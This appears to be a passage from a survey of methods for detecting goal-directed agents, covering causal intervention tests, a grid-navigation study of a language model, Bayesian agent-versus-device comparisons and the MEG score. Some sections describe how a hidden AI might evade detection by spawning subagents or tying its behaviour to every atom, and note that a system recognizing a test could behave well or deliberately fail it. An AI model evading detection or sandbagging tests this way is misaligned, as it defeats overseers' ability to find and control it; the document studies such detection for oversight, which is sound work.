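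| Chance of ending up on the intended side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should therefore switch to the left if the experimenter moves most of the cheese there, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. If both happen, it should choose right again. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would match the real one in the first and last rows, but not in the other two.

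The algorithm turns such experiments into a diagram, and then uses the diagram to identify the agent:

1. Choose two of the six variables and hold the other four fixed. Change the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for all 30 ordered pairs.
2. For each arrow between two mechanism variables, check whether the response depends on consequences further along. The ice affects the mouse's policy, but only because position affects the chance of cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. The arrow from the cheese distribution survives the equivalent check, since nothing in the diagram lies beyond getting the cheese.
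3. Check that each surviving arrow depends on what the mouse's choice can achieve. If the experimenter picks the mouse up and places it at random, its choice has no effect, and the policy stops responding to the distribution of the cheese. An arrow that passes both checks is a *terminal* arrow.
4. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in, and as a goal if its mechanism has a terminal arrow going out.

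For the real mouse, the algorithm labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the goal. It labels position as neither, because position matters to the mouse only as a way of getting cheese. For the clockwork mouse, it finds no arrows into the policy, and so no agent. The algorithm therefore detects whether a system is an agent and also separates what the system wants for its own sake from what it uses as a means.

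Kenton and colleagues use the same reasoning to question an earlier argument about the safety of content recommenders. The worry is that a recommender will push people toward extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier paper proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But engineers usually build such models from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the system's policy. By the test, such a system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The earlier argument would hold only if the predictions came from something other than past clicks.

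### What the causal test requires

The algorithm works only on variables that someone has chosen and labelled by hand. If the experimenter leaves out whether the mouse gets the cheese, the algorithm will identify the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the choice of variables as a frame for the system. Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency in general.

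*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that the algorithm can give different answers for essentially the same model, finding an agent when the diagram includes mechanism variables and none when it doesn't. A reader of the forum version of *Discovering Agents* adds that the paper is inconsistent in how it separates mechanism variables from ordinary ones. One example treats a decision rule as a mechanism, while another treats a model of a user's preferences as an ordinary variable, although it is just as much a mechanism.

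The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no result. It draws an arrow if the policy changes at all, so a mouse that barely adapts counts as an agent just as much as one that adapts perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces this binary result with a continuous score.

A more practical difficulty is that the system must have a chance to learn of the change and adapt. For the mouse, the experimenter would change the ice for a long series of trials, wait until the mouse had stopped learning, and then measure its policy. If the experimenter changed the ice for one trial without warning, even an ideal mouse would go the usual way.

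Some systems cannot adapt by themselves. A thermostat fails the test, but if its designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have wired it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not. This is a problem for an observer who has found a trained system and wants to predict what it will do next. A policy that has stopped learning can still pursue its old goal competently in every situation that resembles its training, so failing the test doesn't make it harmless.

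The paper proves that the algorithm always gives the right diagram, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to replace any rule with any other. Without these assumptions the algorithm can still find decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

The algorithm can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it merges them into one. If each of two agents can affect only the other's goal, it may miss one of them. Merging would be a serious limitation for an observer trying to find several AI systems working together, although it would show that their actions served a common goal.

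### Disturbing a language model agent

*Discovering Agents* works out all its examples from assumed models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI language model. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The researchers made ten random grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid. They stopped a run once it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route.

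They first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. On open grids, 100% were optimal, compared with 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. The model therefore acted much more like a goal-seeker on easy grids than on hard ones, even though its instructions were the same. An observer who saw only its runs through mazes might underestimate how well the goal explained its behaviour.

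They then changed the grids in four ways that left the difficulty the same: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, flipping them along a diagonal, and swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of performance. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

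This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The robot with the faulty wheel does well when the goal is on the right and badly when it is on the left. If the original grids had goals on both sides equally often, reflecting all of them would leave its average performance unchanged. The high share of optimal moves on varied grids is stronger evidence against such a device.

The most informative changes involved keys. In the first version, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. A fixed preference for moving toward the goal would not have been enough, because the model had to get the key first.

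In the second version, the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. In the third version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance.

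Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't completely suppress this. Whatever the cause, an observer who had watched only runs with a locked door would have concluded that the model went to the key only to reach the exit, and would have missed the second influence that removing the door revealed.

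Changing the grid doesn't always reveal why the model made a mistake. A wrong move might mean that the model had no firm goal or that it had misread the map. To distinguish these, the researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since several moves from a square are often equally good, but the result suggests that many apparent lapses in goal-seeking came from misreading the map. An outside observer can't make this comparison, but using simpler maps would help because they leave less to misread.

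### What one environment can't establish

Brett Kagan and colleagues, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an agent. Agency is a capacity, and circumstances may prevent a system from exercising it. The best poker player at a table can lose because of bad cards, and a brain remains capable of agency even if the body can't carry out what the brain intends. Systems with very different internal workings can also perform equally well. Their example is agents that try to keep as many options open as possible, which can match agents that simply maximize reward.

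Interventions fully resolve the first of these examples. An observer who can redeal the cards or swap the players' hands can find out which player is better. Kagan and colleagues appeal to what the player would have done with different cards, which an observer would learn by replaying the game with them.

Interventions partly address the example of different agents that perform equally well. According to the paper, the agents that keep their options open behave in more varied ways than reward maximizers do, so an observer who looked at more than the score could tell the two apart. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, no intervention could distinguish them, but the difference between them would never affect what either did.

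The brain in an unresponsive body is the hard case because no change to its surroundings produces observable behaviour. An outside observer would find no evidence of agency, but would be wrong to conclude that agency was absent. The same applies to an AI system waiting for an opportunity that the experimenter never provides. A system that recognizes an experiment can also behave differently during it. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, if doing so served those goals.

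Kagan and colleagues propose looking instead at how a system processes information, and they describe three classes. A system in the first class reacts to its current input and has no memory. A system in the second has memory but transforms information by fixed rules. In the third, the system's own activity changes these rules. They argue that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are.

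This resembles the test in *Discovering Agents*, since both require a system to change how it responds. But the boundary between the second and third classes depends on how someone describes the system. A program that rewrites its own rules can also be described as a program that follows fixed rewriting rules and stores its current rules in memory. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so no outside experiment could distinguish them. Even thermostats are hard to classify. The paper lists classical on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control.

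Kagan and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to rely on behaviour in one environment, but a less convincing reason to give up on behaviour altogether. By varying the environment, an observer can establish that a system adapts in pursuit of a goal, though a system that does nothing unusual in these tests may still have one.

The owner of the abandoned website could apply this by deleting some of the new edits. If nobody restores them, the owner has learned little, because whoever made them may not have noticed. If they come back within a minute in exactly the same form, an ordinary backup script might be restoring them. Like a thermostat, such a script restores a fixed state by a fixed method. The owner could then block the account that restored the edits. A backup script would stop, but an agent that wanted the edits there might open another account or put the same material on a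 different page. A determined person might do the same, so this would be evidence of an agent but not of an AI.

### Finding the part that does the steering

Even when we know that something is steering events, it can be hard to locate, as Filan's second example shows. If a person's liver stopped working, the person would soon be unable to earn money, and it is difficult to imagine anything else the liver could do that would produce a higher bank balance. Comparing the bank balance with and without a working liver therefore implies, absurdly, that the liver is optimizing it. Flint concludes that asking which part is the optimizer is often a bad question, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and no precise part of it need be the optimizer.

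Someone who wants to switch the optimizer off needs to know which part of the system is responsible. Dovetail's page *Optimizer* suggests changing one region of the system at a time. If the system moves toward its target before the change but not after it, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. The page acknowledges that this method can fail when parts can substitute for each other, because changing any one of them might make no difference even though changing several would stop the optimization.

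Filan later described a related problem in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name refers to philosophical thought experiments in which a person seems responsible for an action even though they could not have done otherwise. Applied to the ball in the valley, the idea might involve one robot that lifts the ball over the barrier and a second that stands by in case the first fails. Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, even though that robot did all the lifting.

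Removal also can't distinguish an optimizer from something it merely depends on, such as a liver or a power supply. Flint's idea of retargeting does better. Damaging a liver can stop a person from earning money, but no small change to a liver would make the person just as determined to give money away, whereas a small change to a robot's stored goal could redirect it in that way. Kenton and colleagues object that it isn't clear how to use retargeting to identify decisions in a causal diagram, because changing almost any variable changes the outcomes to some extent. This objection applies to small shifts in outcomes, but not to a change that leaves the system pursuing a different goal just as robustly. A bigger problem is that an outside observer can rarely make such a precise change.

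### Looking for the most important place

Stuart Armstrong's post *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) proposes taking a snapshot of the world and defining the agent as the part that would be most valuable to know about or to change. Armstrong accepts that an agent could easily hide in the movements of the solar system or the traffic of the internet, but argues that a superintelligent AI with a large effect on the world should be much easier to find, because anyone who wanted to predict the future would need to know about it.

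To define what counts as valuable, Armstrong imagines a second agent that only gathers resources. It sees the whole snapshot but can pass only a limited amount of information to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly mention any powerful rival, since a rival would compete for the same resources. Alternatively, the agent could alter a few details of the snapshot, and the observer would look at which ones it chose.

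A clever AI might try to defeat this test by calculating a number from the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and letting that number determine its behaviour, so that every atom would matter. Armstrong replies that the atoms would matter only because of the AI. Without the AI, their exact positions would not matter, whereas the AI would still matter if the atoms were arranged differently.

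The AI might instead create many independent subagents, so that no single place was especially important. Armstrong suggests following importance through time and looking for a point where it was strongly concentrated before it spread out. An AI that will have a large effect can't easily avoid such a concentration, because the moment when someone switches it on, or when it escapes, will be highly informative about the future. A sudden jump of importance from one place to another would suggest that an agent had created a successor. If changing the original agent's goal would still be very valuable after the jump, the original probably still controls the successor.

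The reply about subagents works only if the observer's record goes back far enough to show the earlier concentration of importance. The owner of the website arrives after the edits have begun and would see only the dispersed importance. The reply also assumes that the agents came from a single source.

One reader commented that Armstrong had defined powerful things rather than agents, which seems right. An asteroid heading for the Earth has no goal, but it would be extremely valuable to know about and to change. On the abandoned website, the most valuable thing to change might be the server, since switching it off would end all the edits at once. Armstrong concedes in the post that the definition doesn't exactly identify agents, but argues that anything it includes by mistake must also be very important. That is a reasonable defence for someone worried about catastrophes, but the observer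 would still need another test to tell the asteroid from the AI.

The proposal also requires an imaginary agent that has a detailed snapshot of the world and can predict the effects of changing it. Another reader asked how anyone could turn the proposal into a working detector, and was told that the idea was very preliminary. The reader had also suggested planting data that exists for only a split second, so that only an AI could notice it and react. This is much less ambitious than Armstrong's proposal, but someone could carry it out.

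### Influence that survives distance

In *Optimization at a Distance*, John Wentworth (2022) starts with the problem of where an agent ends and its environment begins. Drivers often think of the car as part of themselves. Molecules in a person's hair bump into the air, but nobody would call these collisions actions. If someone draws a boundary around a rock and calls everything that crosses it an action, the rock counts as a perfect optimizer for whatever it does.

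Wentworth's solution is to count only optimization of things far away. In a causal diagram, two things are far apart if there are many layers of causes and effects between them, so distance can be in time as well as in space. Someone planning a future party is optimizing something far away, even if the party will be in the same room. A bacterium swimming toward food also counts, because it affects its own future state.

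Most influences fade over such distances. The effects of individual collisions with the air soon disappear, leaving at most a slight change in temperature or pressure, while an invitation to a party can still affect who turns up a month later. Wentworth defines an agent's actions as the small part of its influence that survives. Where the observer draws the agent's boundary is then less important, since the surviving influence is nearly the same whether the boundary encloses the driver or the whole car. Wentworth compares the agent to a phased array, a group of small antennas whose waves combine into one beam that can travel far.

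The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, lets an observer reason backwards from the distant effect. Suppose the observer measures optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what happens with the optimizer and what would happen without it. If everything between the optimizer and the target works the same way in both cases, the divergence cannot grow from one layer to the next. An observer who measures 40 bits of optimization at the target can therefore infer at least 40 bits in the optimizer's direct outputs, but cannot tell from this where the optimizer is.

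Armstrong's test would give a high rank to a server whose failure would stop everything. Under Wentworth's test, the server would matter less unless its many small outputs combined to push something distant toward particular values. But lasting influence doesn't require a goal. One reader wondered about a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into empty space. The information survives perfectly over any distance, and the reader thought the beam might count as optimizing its own future state.

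Another reader imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. The rock then affects distant things, and it isn't obvious whether to draw the boundary around the rock, the person or both. Wentworth replied that the post gave only some necessary conditions and was not meant to settle which boundaries are natural. It left out another necessary condition, that the optimization should be robust to changes in the environment. An observer could check for this by replacing the rock with a different one. If the person pressed buttons according to the new rock and the distant results changed completely, then nothing in the arrangement was defending the original results.

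## Comparing a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one

An observer who has a record of a system's inputs and actions, but cannot interfere with the system, can still compare two explanations of the record. One treats the system as an agent pursuing a goal, and the other as a device following rules. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues compare them by calculating the probability that the system is an agent, given the record and the observer's prior beliefs.

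### Averaging over devices and goals

The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so each side of the comparison is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many possibilities. For devices, it is:

P(actions | device) = sum over all devices of (prior weight × probability that this device takes these actions)

The agent mixture has the same form, with goals in place of devices. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves:

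P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

The experiment used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the system can move up, down, left or right. A device responds to only two things: its last move, and whether the next cell in that direction contains a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons. This makes 24 possible contexts. A device has one rule for each context, such as "if the last move was up and there is a wall ahead, go left". With four possible moves in each context, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of rules.

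Devices can also be unreliable, so the mixture averages over every possible set of move probabilities in each context. This sounds laborious, but it reduces to counting. If the system has been in a context n times and has made a particular move on k of them, the probability that it makes the same move next time is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 4)

The first move in a new context has a probability of 1/4. If the system keeps making the same move there, that move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

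The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon, with a weight of 1/4 each. For each goal, the observer works out the best move from every cell. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, but here the aim is to find out whether the system has any of these goals. The agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and the observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If every cell has a single best move, and the system made the best move r times and some other move w times, the average is:

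P(actions | goal) = (1/3)ʷ × r! × w! ÷ (r + w + 1)!

Suppose the robot from the earlier example starts facing right, crosses its row to the charger in six moves, and has the charger as one of four possible goals. The formula gives 1/7 for the charger. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 1/28, and goals in other directions add almost nothing. Under the device hypothesis, the first five moves, each with an empty cell ahead, have a combined probability of 1/56. The sixth move, with the charger ahead, is in a new context and has a probability of 1/4, which brings the probability of the whole path to 1/224. The likelihood ratio is 8, so an observer who started at even odds becomes 89% confident that the robot is an agent.

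The robot with the faulty wheel would get the same ratio of 8 to 1 if it started at the left end of the row. On a row long enough for 100 moves, the ratio would be 1,700 to 1, even though "always move right" explains the moves just as well as the goal does. This happens because the device mixture treats all move probabilities as equally plausible, so it needs many moves before it predicts with confidence that a device will always do the same thing. A prior that gave more weight to reliable devices would largely fix this.

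### What happened on the grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six trajectories. They report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the device mixture scored 18.16 and the agent mixture 11.31. Starting from even odds, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. The table gives the odds for all six trajectories, calculated in the same way.

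| Trajectory | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.08 | 37.48 | 270 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals, if the agent mixture allows this | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
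| Changing goals, if it does not | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

A system that runs in circles is the clearest case of a device. It repeatedly meets the same four contexts and always responds to each in the same way, so the counting rule soon predicts it well. None of the four goals helps predict its moves. Guessing each move at random would score 34.66 over 25 steps, better than the agent mixture's 37.48 (lower is better).

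The slow route gives even stronger evidence for an agent than the direct route, partly because there are more moves to explain. This is the more surprising result, because the system took almost twice as many steps as it needed. To waste 30 steps, it must have made between 15 and 30 wrong moves out of 66. But a system moving at random would make far more, and the route to the balloon was too complicated for a device that sees only one cell ahead. An observer can therefore recognize an agent that is bad at reaching its goal, given a long enough record.

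The published figures for the system that turns at walls are inconsistent. The two scores differ by 25.46, which gives odds of 110 billion to 1 that the system is a device rather than an agent. But the paper's posterior probability for the agent implies a difference of 17.24, which gives odds of 30 million to 1 for the same conclusion.

The trajectory with a change of goal shows how much the choice of agent model matters. The system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this, so a mixture of agents with fixed goals scores much worse than the devices. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. For an agent that never changes its goal, this adds at most the natural logarithm of t + 1 to the score, where lower is better, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. For the agent that does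 change, it improves the score by 62, enough for the agent explanation to beat the device explanation.

The random trajectory counts as a device with a probability of 92%, which is reasonable because something that moves at random has no goal. But both scores are slightly worse than the 138.63 that random guessing would get, so neither mixture captures any pattern. The posterior probability can't reveal this because it only compares the two mixtures with each other. An observer should also check that the more probable explanation beats random guessing.

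The conclusion also depends on the prior odds. Someone who thought that only one system in a thousand was an agent would put the odds at roughly even after seeing the system go straight to the balloon, though that prior would hardly affect the more extreme cases. The researchers designed the six trajectories themselves, so the results can show only that the method agrees with intuition in clear cases, not how often it would be wrong about unfamiliar systems.

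### Thermostats and Go networks

Outside the grid, the observer needs a way to weigh arbitrary rules against arbitrary goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a description's prior weight for each extra bit of length. If a rule and a goal predict the same actions, the odds between them depend only on their lengths.

The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal take about equally long to describe, so the odds between the two explanations start near even. They stay there however long the observer watches, because both explanations predict the same actions. Replacing the heater with a cooler would distinguish them, since an agent that knew about the change would leave the cooler off in a cold room, while the mechanical rule would turn it on.

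McGregor and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement over whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave like agents in some ways. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* takes the second view, on the grounds that a thermostat only reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives.

That reasoning would also exclude the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network chooses a move directly from the board position, and it plays well even without AlphaGo's search. Orseau and colleagues still regard it as a strong candidate for the intentional stance, because its goal is much simpler to state than its long list of weights. They are right if the question is how best to predict the network, since an opponent can predict its next move without knowing whether it considers alternatives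 internally.

Whether the goal or the weights better explain a Go-playing network's moves depends on how many moves the observer has seen. Suppose that the weights take 10 million bits to write down, that the goal and the rules of Go take 10,000, and that knowing the goal leaves an average of one bit of uncertainty about each move. The goal is then the better explanation for roughly the first 10 million moves. After that, the weights are better because they predict every move exactly. Few observers would ever see that many moves, let alone find the right weights from them.

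### What the observer must already know

The grid test considered only four goals. A system guarding a doorway would match none of them, so the test would probably classify it as a device. Many people would say that the system that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals either, so the calculation never compared that goal with the mechanical rule. Orseau and colleagues argue informally that the rule is simple enough to make the goal unnecessary.

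*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover an animal's goals in most situations, which lets an observer work backwards from its actions to its beliefs. Researchers don't know which drives language models have, if any, so they can't work backwards in the same way. The owner of the abandoned website would have similar trouble. The owner could fairly easily list scripts that might edit old pages, but would find it much harder to list what an AI agent might want from those pages and work out the best edits for each goal.

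Adding every possible goal to the list creates the opposite problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that for any system that responds without randomness, some combination of goal and environment makes its behaviour the only optimal one. They construct an environment in which a system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step, as long as it has always behaved exactly as the original system would. After a single deviation, it has no further chance of success. The original system is certain to succeed eventually, whereas any other system might deviate before its first success.

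Simon McGregor co-wrote both *Agents and Devices* and this proof, and he and his new co-authors now doubt that the earlier paper's method can distinguish agents from other systems, even in principle. The proof rules out a test that looks only for optimal behaviour. But penalizing length, as Kosoy's measure does, removes the contrived goal's advantage. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which goals are better explanations, and that nobody would find the contrived ones useful. Their challenge still holds in part, because the verdict always depends on a prior and is a matter of degree.

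The observer also needs to know where the system ends and what its environment is like. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program that uses a neural network to process what it observes. The agent could include the whole network and its source of random numbers, or only the last few layers. Each choice gives a different record of inputs and actions, which could lead to a different verdict.

In their grid experiments, Orseau and colleagues assumed that the agent knew the whole map. Their general theory allows an agent to start with uncertain beliefs and learn, but the observer must then work out the best action for every combination of goal and beliefs. If the observer wrongly assumes that the agent has an accurate map, an agent that pursues its goal competently can seem to make a series of mistakes. In the language model experiments by Arghal and colleagues, many of the wrong moves were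 probably reasonable given the model's inaccurate map.

### When every program counts as a device

We can avoid choosing a small family of devices by including every computer program and giving shorter ones more weight, as Altair does for coin tosses. This weighting is the *universal prior*, introduced by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. If any program predicts the system correctly, the weighted mixture of programs will soon predict it almost as well. On the grid, the mixture would include devices with memory, which the 24 contexts leave out.

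Unfortunately, "every program" includes programs that plan. One of them is an interpreter that reads in a goal, works out the best actions and takes them. By the paper's definition this is a device, since it is a rule for turning inputs into actions. If the interpreter is c bits long, then an agent whose goal takes n bits to describe is also a device that takes c + n bits. The device mixture therefore gives any record at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the agent mixture gives it, so:

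P(actions | agent) ÷ P(actions | device) ≤ 2ᶜ

The odds in favour of an agent can never exceed this limit, however long the record is. If c is 500 bits, the limit is too high to matter in practice. But c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, c might be only 10 bits, which would cap the odds at about 1,000 to 1. Kosoy's measure has a similar problem with Go, where a short search program can replace the long list of weights.

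Like Kosoy, Orseau and colleagues propose penalizing computing time. Under their *speed prior* for devices, each doubling of the running time roughly halves a program's weight. The interpreter has to do all its planning before it can act, so a program that uses it to imitate an agent now gets a low weight.

This repair penalizes devices, but not agents, for computing time, because the agent mixture assumes that agents can find the best action without using any. Since any device can also be described as an agent whose goal is to act like that device, everything might look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing goals twice as heavily, for example by giving a goal of n bits a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ.

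Doubling the penalty makes little difference in clear cases. For the Go network, it raises the penalty on the goal from 10,000 bits to 20,000, compared with 10 million for the weights. But if the thermostat's rule and goal each take 50 bits, doubling shifts the odds from even to 2⁵⁰ to 1 (about a quadrillion to 1) in favour of a device, even though the thermostat hasn't changed. The paper doesn't explain why the factor should be 2, and its grid results can't help settle this because the grid experiments used neither prior.

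### Later versions of the comparison

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison with a test of consistency. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. The test assigns each internal state of the system a belief about the hidden part, and requires these beliefs to change according to Bayes' rule as inputs arrive. The system counts as an agent, relative to a particular POMDP, if it also acts optimally on those beliefs. This test doesn't require a list of devices, but it does require knowing the system's internal states, so an outside observer can't use it.

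Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compares goals with chance instead of with devices. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do something similar in order to get beyond small gridworlds. They generate some policies by choosing actions at random and others by inventing a random reward function and finding a policy that maximizes it. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell the two kinds apart. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is:

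goal-directedness = p ÷ (1 − p)

This score is a likelihood ratio because the training data contains equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a policy a 90% chance of having come from a reward function, the policy scores 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

Xu and Rivera replace the device mixture with random policies, though they say that the original version seems more elegant. The original also checks whether a short mechanical rule would explain a policy better than a goal. Their test can show that a policy isn't random, but it doesn't make this comparison, because their baseline treats all policies as equally likely. A simple rule like "always turn left" is therefore no more probable than a jumble of unrelated moves.

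In their first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states each. Every state had an action that left the system where it was. How often a policy used these actions was the best clue to whether it maximized a reward, since policies that did so tended to keep moving and to visit states with more options. In less structured environments, however, the optimal policies for different random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies. The classifier would have little to detect there, because almost any behaviour is optimal for at least one reward but not for many.

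They had less success with a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. Their classifiers could distinguish policies trained on different kinds of reward. But when the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, they expected the scores to fall, and the scores barely changed. They call the results of these checks inconclusive.

Finally, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, and others from only one random token per sequence. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still tell the two kinds apart when the models were fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It also placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the two kinds. Xu and Rivera treat learning from fewer tokens as equivalent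 to having a sparse reward, one that is close to zero almost everywhere, and therefore as a sign of goal-directedness.

The experiment shows that a classifier can detect how someone trained a model, but not that the models trained on fewer tokens were pursuing goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses the experiment as an example of looking for goals in a model's internal states, and recommends also studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. An outside observer couldn't use this version because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

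## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who compares an agent with a mixture of devices has to choose the devices and their prior weights, and either choice can change the conclusion. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, defines a score called MEG that avoids these choices by comparing a goal's predictions only with chance.

### The most random way to succeed

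An observer who wants to test a goal must first work out how a system with that goal would behave. If the observer assumed that it would always take the best action, a single mistake would rule the goal out. MacDermott and colleagues instead allow for every level of success, from the best possible to the worst. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the suspected goal as a utility function.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
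3. From these policies, take the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability.

The most random policy is the one with the highest *entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability. Using it keeps habits that have nothing to do with the goal, such as a preference for turning left, out of the prediction. Accuracy here means the average natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the system took. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The formula adds up the gain over all of the system's decisions and averages the total over everything that might happen:

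MEG = average of the sum over decisions of [ln P(action | best-fitting policy) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions)]

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For any given success rate, the most random policy goes toward the cheese that often, whichever side it is on. The policy that best predicts this mouse therefore has a success rate of 80%, and its accuracy is:

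0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from its goal and scores 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The first mouse scores 0.19 nats per choice, so an observer would typically need to watch it make about 24 choices to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. For the second mouse, seven choices would be enough.

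### Three properties of the score

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. This matters because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the standard axioms of rational preference determine a utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

MEG adapts an older method from inverse reinforcement learning, which can fail this test when someone inserts a utility function into it directly. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the older method's accuracy is −0.13 if the utilities are 1 and −1, but −0.018 if they are 2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the utilities are larger. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same change would lower the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a uniform guess. MEG avoids this because the observer refits the level of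 success for each utility function.

The score also stays the same if the observer multiplies the utilities by a negative number, which the axioms do not allow. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs toward it. The paper suggests giving the mouse that runs away a negative score if this seems wrong. The unsigned score is better for detection because reliable avoidance is also evidence of steering.

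Second, the score is never below zero and cannot exceed the sum of ln(number of available actions) over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if there is only one optimal policy and the system follows it. If the robot on the grid makes six moves to reach its charger, with four options for each move, the maximum is 6 × ln 4, or 8.3 nats (12 bits). Longer tasks have higher maximums, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't necessarily mean that a system pursues its goal more reliably.

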